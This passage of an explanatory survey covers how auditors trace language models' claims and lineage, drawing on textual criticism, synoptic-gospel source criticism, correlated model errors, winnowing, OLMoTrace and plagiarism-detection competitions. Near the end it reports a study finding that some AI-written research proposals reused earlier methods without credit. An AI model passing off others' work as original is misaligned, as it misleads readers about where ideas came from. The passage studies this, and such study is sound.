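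Zhang and colleagues count two models as related if they belong to the same family, so you can't tell from a high score whether one is the parent of the other or whether they are siblings. They also group models by starting weights, so a Mistral model trained on answers from a model in another family stays in the Mistral group. In the bridge example, model B got its wrong date from model A's answers. The experiment was not designed to detect that kind of descent, and would have counted A and B as unrelated.

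Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to evade the test. A developer who expected the test could retrain a model to answer MMLU questions differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions as a defence.

### Family trees from ordinary output

The Stemma test compares two models at a time, but others have tried to draw the whole family tree. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) adapted a method from population genetics, treating the opening of a text as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. They took 128 lines of mathematics or code, cut each one off after 20 to 100 characters and sampled 32 continuations from every model. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation because models divide words into tokens differently. They note that an opening such as "May the force be with" would be useless for telling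 models apart because every model continues with "you".

The similarity of two models is:

similarity = Σ(*P*₁ × *P*₂) ÷ √(Σ*P*₁² × Σ*P*₂²)

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the shares of model 1's and model 2's samples that have a given continuation, and the sums run over all continuations of all the openings. Suppose there is only one opening, which model 1 continues with "x" 90% of the time and "y" 10%, while model 2 gives each 50% of the time. The numerator is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, the denominator is √(0.82 × 0.5) = 0.64, and the similarity is 0.78. The similarity ranges from 0, for models with no continuation in common, to 1, for identical models. The distance between two models is the negative logarithm of their similarity, and a standard program uses these distances to join the closest models into a tree.

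Yax and colleagues tested this on five members of the Mistral family whose makers had published their ancestry. They recovered the true tree with the mathematical openings. They also recovered its shape with the code openings but misplaced the root, the same difficulty that divided the editors of the *Lai de l'Ombre*. Five models can form only 15 different unrooted trees of this kind, so the test was not very demanding. The researchers then applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and most fell into their known families.

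The branching points in a manuscript tree usually represent lost copies, but a language model's ancestor is often still available. Mistral 7B, the parent of several models in the study, was also tested. The program can't place a parent at a branching point, so it puts Mistral 7B at the end of a branch, beside its descendants.

Some of the groups don't reflect descent. OPT, Pythia and a version of Falcon came from different developers but ended up close together. Yax and colleagues attribute this to training data, since each developer had used its own version of Common Crawl. Some GPT-3 models were nearby, so they infer that OpenAI may have used Common Crawl for those too. Such a group is a false positive for an auditor interested in lineage, but it is encouraging for anyone trying to trace claims to documents, because it suggests that a shared corpus has a detectable effect on what models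 write. The only evidence, though, is the models' positions on a tree, which don't identify any particular document.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compared models by the meaning of their whole answers. They put 600 prompts to 305 models and used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They joined each model's 600 lists into one and compressed it into a short list, the model's "DNA". Random compression is enough because it approximately preserves the distances between models. They then trained a classifier on pairs of models labelled as related or unrelated.

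The best version of the classifier reached an AUC of 0.992, against 0.788 for one based on PhyloLM's distances. These figures aren't comparable with the Stemma test's 0.967. The related pairs came from Hugging Face, where developers publish models and can record what they built them from, and the unrelated pairs were random. Most random pairs are easy to tell apart, whereas the Stemma experiment deliberately included three separate Qwen families with similar designs. Wu and colleagues also had only 166 pairs and tested on about 33 at a time.

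The method scored about equally well when the prompts were strings of random words, such as "disdain chapel intention gymnast activation". It therefore detects a general tendency of the model that depends little on what the model has learned about any topic. The method may still help fill gaps in the record of how models were built. The makers of two models, Vicuna and Orca 2, said they started from Llama but didn't name the version. Wu and colleagues' map places Vicuna among the basic Llama models and Orca 2 among the chat versions. This plausibly indicates which version each started from, though nobody has confirmed it from the developers' records.

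In editorial terms, both methods measure kinship by overall resemblance and give no extra weight to distinctive mistakes. Palimpsestic membership inference instead tests for traces of the order in which a developer presented the training data.

### Overused phrases and the DeepSeek claim

Language models also have verbal habits that a reader can recognise. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) collected stories from 67 models and identified the words and phrases that each used far more often than human writers do. The name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as frequent in stories by Gemma-3-12b, a Google model, as in human text. Each model's "fingerprint" consists of its 120 most overused words, 40 most overused two-word phrases and 40 most overused three-word phrases. A phrase must appear in answers to at least three different prompts, so that one repetitive story doesn't distort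 the list. The distance between two models depends on how differently they rank the same items, and a clustering program turns the distances into a tree.

Models from the same family tend to group together, but many of the habits are nearly universal. "Flickered" was on the list of 66 of the 67 models, and "voice barely above a whisper" (without its small words) was on the list of 46. Agreement on "flickered" is therefore almost no evidence of kinship. An editor would look for phrases that only two or three models overuse, but the distance measure doesn't give those phrases more weight.

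A little training on style can hide a model's ancestry. Paech and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-3-12b to avoid its overused phrases and placed the result on the tree with the others. It appeared closer to the human authors than any other model did, although it was derived entirely from Gemma.

According to iAfrica, Sam Paech used this kind of evidence in 2025 to suggest that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had switched from training on text generated by OpenAI's models to training on text generated by Google's Gemini. He pointed to similarities between the wording of an updated DeepSeek model, R1-0528, and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another developer thought that the reasoning DeepSeek's model wrote out before its answers also resembled Gemini's.

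The National CIO Review's *Suspicions Rise as New DeepSeek Model Mimics Google's Gemini* gives a rival explanation. The open web is now full of AI-generated text, so companies that scrape it may end up with similar models without copying from one another. In textual criticism, this would be mixed descent on a huge scale, with every model drawing on a common pool.

Paech's argument is stronger than one based on resemblance alone, because it concerns a change between two versions of DeepSeek's model. General exposure to AI text should have pushed other companies' models in the same direction at about the same time. If only DeepSeek's model moved toward Gemini's, a specific source becomes much more likely. A tree alone isn't enough to establish the link, because clustering programs give every model a nearest neighbour, whether or not the two are related. Even if the link is real, DeepSeek might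 have collected Gemini's answers itself, or bought or downloaded a dataset that already contained them.

### Separating two known parents

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, so the result depends on both the student's starting weights and the teacher's examples. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two contributions sentence by sentence. They studied models that had learned to reason through difficult problems by imitating a stronger model's written solutions.

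The distilled model first writes an answer to a new problem. The researchers then feed that answer to three models: the teacher, the original student and the distilled model itself. For each sentence they calculate how probable each model finds it, given everything before it. (The figure is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which prevents long sentences from scoring low merely because they are long.) They sort the sentences as follows:

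| Probabilities of the sentence | Label |
| --- | --- |
| Nearly equal under all three models | Shared |
| Clearly higher under the teacher than under the original student | Teacher |
| Clearly higher under the original student than under the teacher | Student |
| Similar under teacher and student, but different (usually higher) under the distilled model | Boosted |

An editor does something similar with a contaminated manuscript when both of the scribe's exemplars survive. The editor looks at the places where the exemplars differ, because only those places show which one the scribe was following.

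Liu and colleagues applied the method to three public models' answers to problems in mathematics and science. On average, more than 70% of the sentences at a given position in the answer were teacher or boosted sentences. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where the model analyses the problem and plans its solution. So the teacher's influence persisted on problems that were not in the training examples, although much of the effect of distillation was to strengthen habits that both models already had.

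To assign the labels, the auditor must already know the parents and be able to get probabilities from both. One of the three models, LIMO-v2, had several teachers, so Liu and colleagues had to repeat the analysis with different ones. The method could also attribute sentences to the wrong teacher. A strong reasoning model that had no part in the training might well give the same sentences higher probabilities than the weaker student does, and the program would still label them "teacher".

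### From models to documents

Nearly all of this work traces models to other models. Liu and colleagues describe their aim as a shift from "data membership to the lineage of the models themselves". The town with the stone bridge could learn from a positive result that one model came from another, but not which web page supplied the wrong date. Only one of the cases above, "vegetative electron microscopy", traces a model's output back toward documents, and it gets no further than an archive of billions of pages.

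*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) connects a model's behaviour with its training text through how often tokens follow a given context. These frequencies show what is common in a corpus, whereas an editor relies on what is rare. No published method yet does for claims and documents what the Stemma test does for pairs of models.

An auditor could collect the pages about the bridge and list the places where they differ, such as the opening date, the number of arches and the spelling of the architect's name. The auditor would then find errors that occur on only one page and ask model A about each of them several times, in different words. To estimate how often the errors arise by chance, the auditor would put the same questions to models that were certainly not trained on that page. If model A repeated three of the page's errors and the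 other models repeated none, the page or a close copy of it would be a strong candidate for the source of model A's claims.

The main obstacle is that a source may contain too few errors. The Stemma test can choose its 40 questions from thousands, because a model makes mistakes on every subject. A tourist page about a bridge might contain two or three errors, and the model may have retained none of them.

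## How historians judge whether sources are independent

Comparing two accounts can show that one depends on the other even when neither contains a distinctive mistake. Historians make this kind of comparison, called source criticism, when several authors tell the same story in their own words. They identify the sources behind a text, decide which account depends on which, and count only independent accounts as corroboration. Source critics compare different works whose authors rewrote, shortened and combined what they had read, whereas textual critics compare copies of one work made by scribes who meant to reproduce it.

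Langlois and Seignobos (1898) explain in *Introduction to the Study of History* why historians check whether sources are independent. If three chroniclers report an event and two of them copied the third, the event has only one witness. Einhard, who wrote about Charlemagne in the ninth century, borrowed some passages from the Roman biographer Suetonius, so a historian who took them at face value would mistake descriptions of Roman emperors for evidence about Charlemagne.

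A source critic looks for shared choices as well as shared errors. Two people who watch a complicated event will not pick out the same details and put them in the same order. If two accounts match in this way, one probably used the other, or both used a third. So two accounts that differ in most respects but agree on a few points support those points better than two accounts that match throughout.

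Witnesses can also lose their independence without copying. They may have let one person write for the whole group, or a shared prejudice may have led them all to the same mistake. Langlois and Seignobos put the burden of proof on the historian, who must show that the accounts are independent before treating their agreement as conclusive.

### The Synoptic problem

The best-known case is the relation between the gospels of Matthew, Mark and Luke. Scholars call them the synoptic gospels because they are similar enough to read side by side. According to *Probabilistic, statistical and algorithmic aspects of the similarity of texts* (2015), around 80% of Mark's verses also appear in Matthew and Luke. Scholars call the material in all three gospels the triple tradition. They call the material that only Matthew and Luke share, mostly sayings of Jesus, the double tradition. The synoptic problem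 is to work out which of the gospel writers used the others' work.

Verbatim agreement shows that the authors drew on a common text. Mark and Matthew both interrupt a speech about a coming disaster to add "let the reader understand". Two authors working from separate memories of the speech would hardly insert the same aside to a reader at the same point. But the aside doesn't show whether Matthew copied Mark, Mark copied Matthew, or both copied something else.

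The order of the episodes that Matthew, Mark and Luke share narrows the possible relationships between them. When Matthew or Luke puts an episode in a different place from Mark, the other usually agrees with Mark, so Mark is the link between the other two. This pattern would arise if Matthew and Luke both copied Mark, if Mark combined Matthew and Luke, or if Mark copied one of them and the other copied him. Many scholars took it as proof that Mark wrote first, but Goodacre (1998), in *Fatigue in the Synoptics*, lists order among the arguments for Mark's priority that scholars now consider reversible.

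Goodacre's own argument is meant to establish which author copied the other. An author who rewrites a source may change a detail at the start of a passage and then lapse into the source's version, which Goodacre calls editorial fatigue. In Mark's story of the death of John the Baptist, Herod is always "king". Matthew begins with Herod's correct title, "tetrarch", but calls him "the king" halfway through. In Mark, Herod's wife wants John dead and Herod protects him, so Herod is grieved when she gets her way. In Matthew, Herod himself wants to kill John, yet he still grieves.

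Luke makes similar slips. He moves the feeding of the five thousand to the town of Bethsaida, but the disciples still complain that they are in a desert place. Matthew's version is also set in a desert, and Luke could have been following that, as Goodacre acknowledges in a note. This weakens the slip as evidence that Luke used Mark. The healing of a paralysed man is better evidence, because Luke has men climb onto the roof of a house that he never says Jesus entered. Mark mentions the house at the start, while Matthew doesn't mention one.

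In nearly all of Goodacre's examples, the change at the start is typical of Matthew or Luke, and the later lapse agrees with Mark. He finds no passage in which Mark begins in his own manner and lapses into Matthew's or Luke's. His argument depends on this pattern, because untidy writing alone would not prove anything, and Mark is often untidy.

### With Q and without it

Scholars still defend at least four solutions.

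| Solution | Who used whom | Where the double tradition came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-source | Matthew and Luke each used Mark | Both used Q, a lost collection of sayings |
| Farrer | Matthew used Mark; Luke used both | Luke took it from Matthew |
| Matthean posteriority | Luke used Mark; Matthew used both | Matthew took it from Luke |
| Two-gospel | Luke used Matthew; Mark used both | Luke took it from Matthew |

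Fatigue counts against the two-gospel solution, in which Mark wrote last. It is much less help in choosing among the other three solutions. In Luke's parable of the pounds, a nobleman gives ten servants one pound each, but only "the first", "the second" and "the other" report back. Matthew's version has three servants throughout. Luke was probably adapting a story about three servants, but he could have found it in Matthew or in Q.

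To break the tie, Goodacre argues that if Matthew and Luke both used Q, Matthew should sometimes lapse in the double tradition, as he does when he rewrites Mark. Goodacre could find no examples. Hägerland (2019), in *Editorial Fatigue and the Existence of Q*, replies that Matthew need not have treated Q as he treated Mark. He also offers an example of a lapse. Matthew has John the Baptist denounce a group of Pharisees and Sadducees, then tell the same people that he baptises them, which fits Luke's audience of ordinary people better.

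Watson (2009) argues in *Q as hypothesis* that only a full reconstruction of the editing can settle the matter. Scholars would have to work out how Matthew and Luke edited their sources if Q existed, and how Luke edited his if he used Matthew, then decide which account is more plausible. The rival solutions persist because that decision depends heavily on what one thinks an ancient author would do, and no copy of Q has been found to check it against.

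Historians can sometimes count independent sources without settling this dispute. Under all four solutions, a saying found only in Matthew and Luke counts once, since both versions go back to Q or one author took it from the other. The count can differ for a saying that is also in Mark. Defenders of Q often treat Mark and Q as two independent sources for it, but without Q, Matthew may simply have expanded Mark, leaving only one source.

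### How fifty web pages become one report

The same procedure works for a claim made by a language model. Suppose an auditor checks model A's date for the stone bridge and finds fifty web pages that give 1874, including the travel site, the tourist page, the quiz site and the newspaper. Archived versions show when each page first had the date, a kind of record that historians don't have for the gospels.

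| What the auditor finds | Pages removed | Pages left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages that give 1874 | – | 50 |
| Pages that repeat a sentence from the tourist page | 27 | 23 |
| Pages that link to the travel site for the date | 12 | 11 |
| Pages with the quiz site's misspelling of the architect's name | 7 | 4 |
| The quiz site, which copied the tourist page, and the newspaper, whose reporter rang the tourist office | 2 | 2 |
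| The tourist page, which credits the travel site | 1 | 1 |

Only the travel site is left, and it credits the blog. The blogger typed the date wrong, so the fifty pages count as one mistaken report. The county archive's page gives 1847. If an archivist took that date from the council's minutes, the archive's page is better evidence than the other fifty together.

Agreement on the date alone doesn't prove copying, so the evidence for it has to come from the links, the borrowed sentence and the misspelling. Real searches will also turn up pages with no such clues. Under Langlois and Seignobos's rule, these pages don't count as further support until someone shows where their date came from. This may undercount the evidence for a true claim, but otherwise anyone could make a false claim look better supported by repeating it.

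The result is about the claim's support on the web. It doesn't establish which of the fifty pages model A learned from.

### Whether several models count as several witnesses

An auditor might try to avoid this work by asking other models. If five models from five companies all give 1874, their agreement adds no eyewitness evidence of the bridge's opening, though it can make the date look well supported. At most, it makes a random slip in the first answer less likely, and even that depends on the models not making the same mistakes.

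They often do. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models from different companies ten yes/no questions about each of 300 writing systems. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and they answered between 74.5% and 81.5% of the questions correctly. All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000. If their errors were independent and every question equally hard, the expected number would be:

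3,000 × 0.255 × 0.206 × 0.185 × 0.188 ≈ 5.5

Fukui attributes the excess to the text that all four models learned from. That is plausible, but the figure of 172 exaggerates the evidence for it. Some questions are harder than others, which alone would make the models fail together more often than this calculation predicts. On a yes/no question, all models that are wrong give the same wrong answer. And 75 of the 172 errors concern whether a script is "used for religion", where experts could reasonably dispute the answer key, so excluding that question leaves 97.

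Of the 172 wrong answers, 137 were "yes". A general tendency to answer yes would produce some of these even in models with no training text in common. Fukui asked each question in only one form, so the experiment can't distinguish such a tendency from a shared false belief.

Agreement on one of several wrong options is better evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more on their errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87%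 of the questions that both got wrong, though the companies have disclosed no link between them. Training on the same web pages seems unlikely to produce a match that close, so this pair would be a good candidate for a lineage test.

A simple formula from *Odds Law* (2026) converts the correlation between voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective voters = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × γ)

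Here *n* is the number of voters and γ is the average correlation between them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models and found an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Adding models soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.1, for example, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

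Choosing models that look different doesn't reliably make them independent. The ten models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't account for the errors they shared. Letting models confer makes them less independent, as one would expect with human witnesses. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three models that debated for twelve rounds were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each reconsidered its answer alone.

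Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had some success by selecting models whose answers to unrelated prompts were put together differently. They measured this difference by how poorly two models' answers compressed as a single file, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Under majority vote, the most diverse groups of five gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The improvement is small, and even a diverse group can still agree on a false answer.

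### What shared wrong answers have in common

Shared errors can help trace provenance because they may point to a common source, but they can also have other causes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had fifteen models make rough numerical estimates and found that their errors on the same items correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the effect of extreme values. Similar training text, the way the questions were written, or mistakes in the answer key could explain this. Removing the 5.5% of items with a suspect key made little difference, which leaves the other two explanations. Errors were not noticeably more alike among models from the same family than among the rest.

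Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the letter of the correct answer can lead models to get the same multiple-choice questions right or wrong, even without a shared gap in knowledge. Ali put 500 questions to 24 models and looked for groups of questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what differences in overall skill would produce. Ali then moved the options to different letters to see whether the same questions stayed grouped, as they should if the models lacked some piece of knowledge. The strongest grouping followed the letter of the correct answer (a correlation of 0.60 to 0.64) and barely followed the question (−0.06 to 0.16).

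Much of this came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" in 81% of its replies when the options were in their original order. Questions whose answer was A therefore looked like ones it could answer. Ali then counted a model's answer to a question as correct only if it was right in all four orderings of the options. This left only a marginal excess, which depended largely on two pairs of near-duplicate models and possibly also on Llama-3.2-1B.

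Ali recorded only whether each answer was right, not which wrong option a model chose, so the result doesn't overturn the 87% agreement on Colombian law. It does mean an auditor should reorder the answer options before treating a shared wrong answer as a sign of a shared source, as the Stemma test already does.

### Sources blended without seams

Source critics separate a composite text into its sources by looking for changes of style, contradictions and jumps in the argument. When an author has written everything in one colourless style, they may be unable to do this, and Langlois and Seignobos think it "better to confess the fact than to multiply hypotheses". Language models often write in such a style. Model A could combine the bridge's date from one page, the number of arches from another and the architect's name from a third in one smooth sentence. The auditor can trace each of the three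 claims separately, but the style doesn't show where one source ends and the next begins.

Blending can also produce a claim that appears in no source. If one page gives the cost of the bridge as £8,000 and another as £12,000, a model might output "about £10,000", and a search for that figure would find neither page.

Editorial fatigue is unlikely to help trace a language model's claims, because it depends on an author following one source through a passage. It might appear when a model rewrites a document supplied in its input, for example if the model changes a name in the first paragraph but goes back to the original name in the fourth. A model that answers from its weights has no document to follow, so an inconsistency in its answer may just be a mistake.

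Biblical scholars can check their methods on composite texts whose sources survive. *Diatessaron and the Study of the Pentateuch* describes one such text, the Diatessaron, an ancient work that weaves the four gospels into a single story. Scholars can also pretend that Mark is lost and rebuild it from Matthew and Luke, as they rebuild Q. Weaks (2010) did this in *Mark without Mark* to assess how far to trust a rebuilt Q. Eve had suggested in *Reconstructing Mark* that the result would be too poor to support what scholars now say about Mark. The rebuilt text would lack anything that both Matthew and Luke left out, and a critic could not know how much was missing.

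The invented encyclopaedia articles that Li and colleagues used allow a similar check on language models, although nobody had to work out how several articles had contributed to the same answer.

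## Matching a model's output against its training text

An auditor with a model's full training corpus can search everything the model learned from, which nobody can do with the books that Matthew and Luke had read. An obvious first step is to look in the corpus for the model's own words. Teachers and publishers do something similar when they check essays, computer code and papers for plagiarism. This is the most direct way to look for a source by comparing texts, because anyone can read the two passages side by side.

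Plagiarism detection has two stages. A program first searches a large collection for documents that the suspicious text may have drawn on (source retrieval). It then compares the text with each candidate to find matching passages (text alignment). *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), from a long-running series of competitions in text analysis, describes both stages. Retrieval should sometimes return nothing, because the collection may not contain a source. Alignment may have to match one paragraph with several, because a plagiarist may have merged paragraphs or expanded one into several.

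### Winnowing

Comparing every passage in a large collection with every other is too slow. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes a method that stores only a small sample of each document, its fingerprints, and still catches every long match.

The program removes spaces, punctuation and capitals, then cuts the text into overlapping pieces of *k* characters. With *k* = 5, the word "keystone" gives "keyst", "eysto", "yston" and "stone". A hash function turns each piece into a number, with identical pieces getting the same number. The program then slides a window of *w* numbers along the sequence and keeps the smallest number in each window.

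Suppose one page about the stone bridge contains "the keystone is" and another contains "its keystone fell". The two phrases share a run of exactly eight characters. With a window of four and invented hash numbers, the result is:

| Text | Numbers for its pieces, in order | Fingerprints kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| thekeystoneis | 71, 25, 90, **42, 17, 63, 88**, 34, 56 | 25, 17, 34 |
| itskeystonefell | 58, 80, 12, **42, 17, 63, 88**, 29, 74, 95, 51 | 12, 17, 29 |

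The four pieces of "keystone" (in bold) fill one window in both texts. The smallest number in that window is 17 regardless of the surrounding text, so both texts keep 17 and the program finds the match. Any shared run of eight characters contains four pieces, so it fills a window. In general, the program always catches a shared run of *w* + *k* − 1 characters. A run of seven gives only three pieces, so every window also includes a number from outside the run. If an outside number is the smallest in every window, the program misses the match. It never reports a match shorter than five characters.

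Pieces of five characters are far too short for real use. Schleimer and colleagues used pieces of 50 characters and a window of 100 on 500,000 web pages, which guarantees catching any shared run of at least 149 characters. The program kept about 2% of the numbers. An older method, which keeps every number divisible by 50, stored about as many but left one stretch of nearly 30,000 characters without a fingerprint, so it would have missed anything copied only from that stretch.

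One of the three also runs MOSS, a service that checks programming assignments for copying. They found a fairly sharp threshold for the length of the pieces. With pieces longer than the threshold, most matches came from copying, but with slightly shorter pieces, many obvious coincidences appeared. MOSS also ignores any match with material that the instructor handed out. This follows the editor's rule about trivial errors, which applies to web pages too. In a sample of 20,000 pages, 82% of the fingerprints occurred only once, but one piece of text occurred 3,270 times, and the most common pieces included menus and legal disclaimers. If a language model reproduces a standard disclaimer, the match is almost no evidence of which page it learned from.

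### How OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shows which parts of an answer by an OLMo model, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), appear word for word in the model's full training data. For OLMo 2 32B, that data consists of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training. In a test on 98 conversations, the tool took 4.46 seconds on average to find the matches and fetch the documents for an answer of about 458 tokens. Ai2 has since extended the tool to Olmo 3, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in November 2025.

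The speed comes from an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in dictionary order of the text that starts there. All the places where "opened in 1874" occurs are therefore next to one another in the list, however far apart the documents are. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, determines which half the phrase must be in, and repeats with that half. About 40 steps are enough for a list of a trillion entries.

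The program has to find the longest match starting at each token of the answer. It could search for one token, then two, then three, but Liu and colleagues found a shortcut. The program looks up all the remaining text of the answer, for example "opened in 1874 and carried the main road". This text is almost certainly not in the corpus, but the search ends at the place in the list where it would have been. Its neighbours there might be "opened in 1874 after two years of work" and "opened in 1874 by the mayor". One of the two neighbours must share the longest possible opening with the text, so the longest match is "opened in 1874". The program needs only one search per token and can run the searches at the same time.

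It then discards any match that lies inside a longer one, leaving the maximal matching spans. Each span must stay within one sentence and contain only whole words.

Most of these spans are ordinary phrases, so the program keeps only the most distinctive, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It multiplies the frequencies of each span's tokens in the training data and keeps the spans with the lowest products. For example, five tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus give 1 in 10 billion, while three that each make up 1 in 100,000 give 1 in a million billion, so the program would choose the shorter span. Choosing spans this way instead of by length raised the share of top-ranked documents that were relevant from 57.1% to 64.3%.

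For each span it keeps, the program fetches up to ten documents that contain it, chosen at random if there are more. Finally, it merges overlapping spans and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula. BM25 compares the words in each document with those in the user's question and the model's answer, giving rare words more weight. If a thousand pages share a sentence about the bridge, the user sees a random ten, and the page that the others copied is probably not among them.

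### What a match means

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the documents from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document for each answer averaged 1.82, and the first five averaged 1.50. Just over a third of the first documents scored below 2, meaning they were on a different or broader topic or had too little information to judge. A human expert had rated results from an earlier version of the tool slightly more generously than GPT-4o did, so GPT-4o wasn't unduly lenient. But Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o's ratings to choose the tool's settings, which may have inflated the final scores. The ratings also measure only whether a document is about the right subject, not whether the model learned anything from it.

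The examples vary in strength. When OLMo stated that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found those words in the corpus and linked to web pages where a user could check the claim. In a story in the style of Tolkien, it matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. In the post-training data, it also found one step of OLMo's solution to a competition problem, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* describes a mathematical solution as memorised, but the match in Liu and colleagues' printed example covers only this step, which any student of combinatorics might write.

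According to The Decoder, Ai2 also traced a model's false statement about its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, to examples used in fine-tuning. This case is more persuasive, because a wrong date is the kind of error that editors look for. The trace also lets the developer correct the examples. Jiacheng Liu, OLMoTrace's lead author, told VentureBeat that the team had used the tool to discover that some of OLMo 2's post-training data "was not good".

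Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as citations or evidence for it. VentureBeat claims much more, describing the tool as showing users "exactly where and how the model learned the information". The researchers chose to search for shared wording because documents that share it are likely to have influenced the answer, but the tool doesn't test whether a particular document did. The model may have learned the fact from a page that worded it differently, as the tourist page does with "built 1874", and models can even complete passages that never appeared in full in their training data.

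### When the wording changes

Winnowing and OLMoTrace need identical text, and a language model can reword a page in seconds. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) measured how much such rewording affects the alignment stage. They took pairs of scientific papers on similar subjects, had a language model paraphrase paragraphs from one, and inserted the paraphrases into the other. Each program received both papers and had to mark the borrowed passages.

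One program, a baseline from the 2012 competition, looked for shared n-grams (runs of consecutive words). Another used embeddings from the Linq model. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning, so passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings even if they share few words.

| Program | 2012 texts: borrowed text found | 2012 texts: flagged text that was borrowed | 2025 paraphrases: borrowed text found | 2025 paraphrases: flagged text that was borrowed |
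| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared n-grams | 35% | 99% | 8% | 59% |
| Linq embeddings | 45% | 71% | 82% | 58% |

Embeddings found most of the borrowed text that paraphrasing had hidden, but 42% of the text they flagged was not borrowed. Three-quarters of the pairs in the competition contained plagiarism, so the proportion of false alarms would be much higher in a collection where borrowing is rare. Two other embedding programs were more likely to flag a paragraph that was not borrowed but had been reworded by a model than one that was borrowed. Greiner-Petter and colleagues point out that such mistakes could lead to false accusations. They had deliberately paired similar papers, which made the task harder, but an auditor looking for the source of a date would face the same difficulty, because pages about the same bridge resemble one another.

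*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the next year's competition, which tested retrieval. Language models merged two, three or four papers into one, and programs had to find the originals among 100,000 papers. This time embeddings did worse than a search for shared words. The embedding model Linq placed 45% of the sources among its first ten results, compared with 58% for BM25. Technical terms often survive paraphrasing, and a long paper contains many of them. The best entry reached 85% by searching for each sentence separately, with both BM25 and embeddings, and combining the results. Searching by sentence worked better than searching by longer passage, probably because a single sentence is less likely to mix several sources.

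The 85% is probably optimistic. The organisers had used other language models to select 200 test papers that still contained recoverable traces of their sources. Even so, one of the 200 defeated every program. Its sources were about turning stories into videos and about a type of image-processing network, but the generated paper was about digital health tools. It had apparently lost all connection with them. On a second set of 543 papers, made without this selection, BM25 found 55% of the sources and the best program tested found 80%. (The overall winner did not take part in that test.)

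Greiner-Petter and colleagues also noticed that models seldom change numbers when they paraphrase. The wrong date, 1874, would therefore probably remain after rewording. But a program that searched only for matching numbers found 17% of the sources, so a search needs other clues besides the date.

Several paraphrases of a text may be more useful than one for finding the original. Aguilar-Canto, Espinosa-Juárez and Calvo (2025), in *Simulating Complex Immediate Textual Variation with Large Language Models*, treated six models as scribes and had each reword 100 invented news stories. The median of the embeddings of each story's paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.96 to the original's embedding, on a scale where 1 is identical, while the individual models' paraphrases averaged between 0.85 and 0.95. An auditor might therefore ask a model the same question several times and search with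 the median of the answers' embeddings. However, the experiment did not test such a search, and all the stories followed the same template, so two unrelated stories might also have had similar embeddings.

Methods that match words have even more trouble with translation. If model A had learned the date from a German page, its English answer would share little with that page except "1874" and the architect's name. An embedding model trained on both languages could still match the two, but neither PAN competition tested this. Occasionally a translation leaves its own trace, such as "vegetative electron microscopy", which apparently came from the one-dot slip in Farsi.

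### Borrowed ideas in AI-written research

A language model can reproduce a research paper's method without its wording. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 research proposals and papers written by language models. Earlier reviewers had judged such proposals for novelty, but Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts concluded that 18 of the 50 (36%) either matched an existing method step by step or took a large part of their method from a few earlier papers without credit. The earlier papers' authors confirmed this for 12 (24%), and could not be reached for most of the others.

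One proposal, published as an example of a model's original ideas, followed an existing paper on measuring a model's uncertainty but replaced the paper's term "weighted adjacency matrix" with "resonance graph". A search for shared phrases would not connect the two.

The experts' instructions may have encouraged them to find too much reuse, and source authors lowered four of the scores by two points or more. A bigger problem is that the experts examined no proposals written by people. Human researchers also reuse methods without credit, sometimes because they don't know of the earlier work, so the 24% figure is not evidence that language models do it more often.

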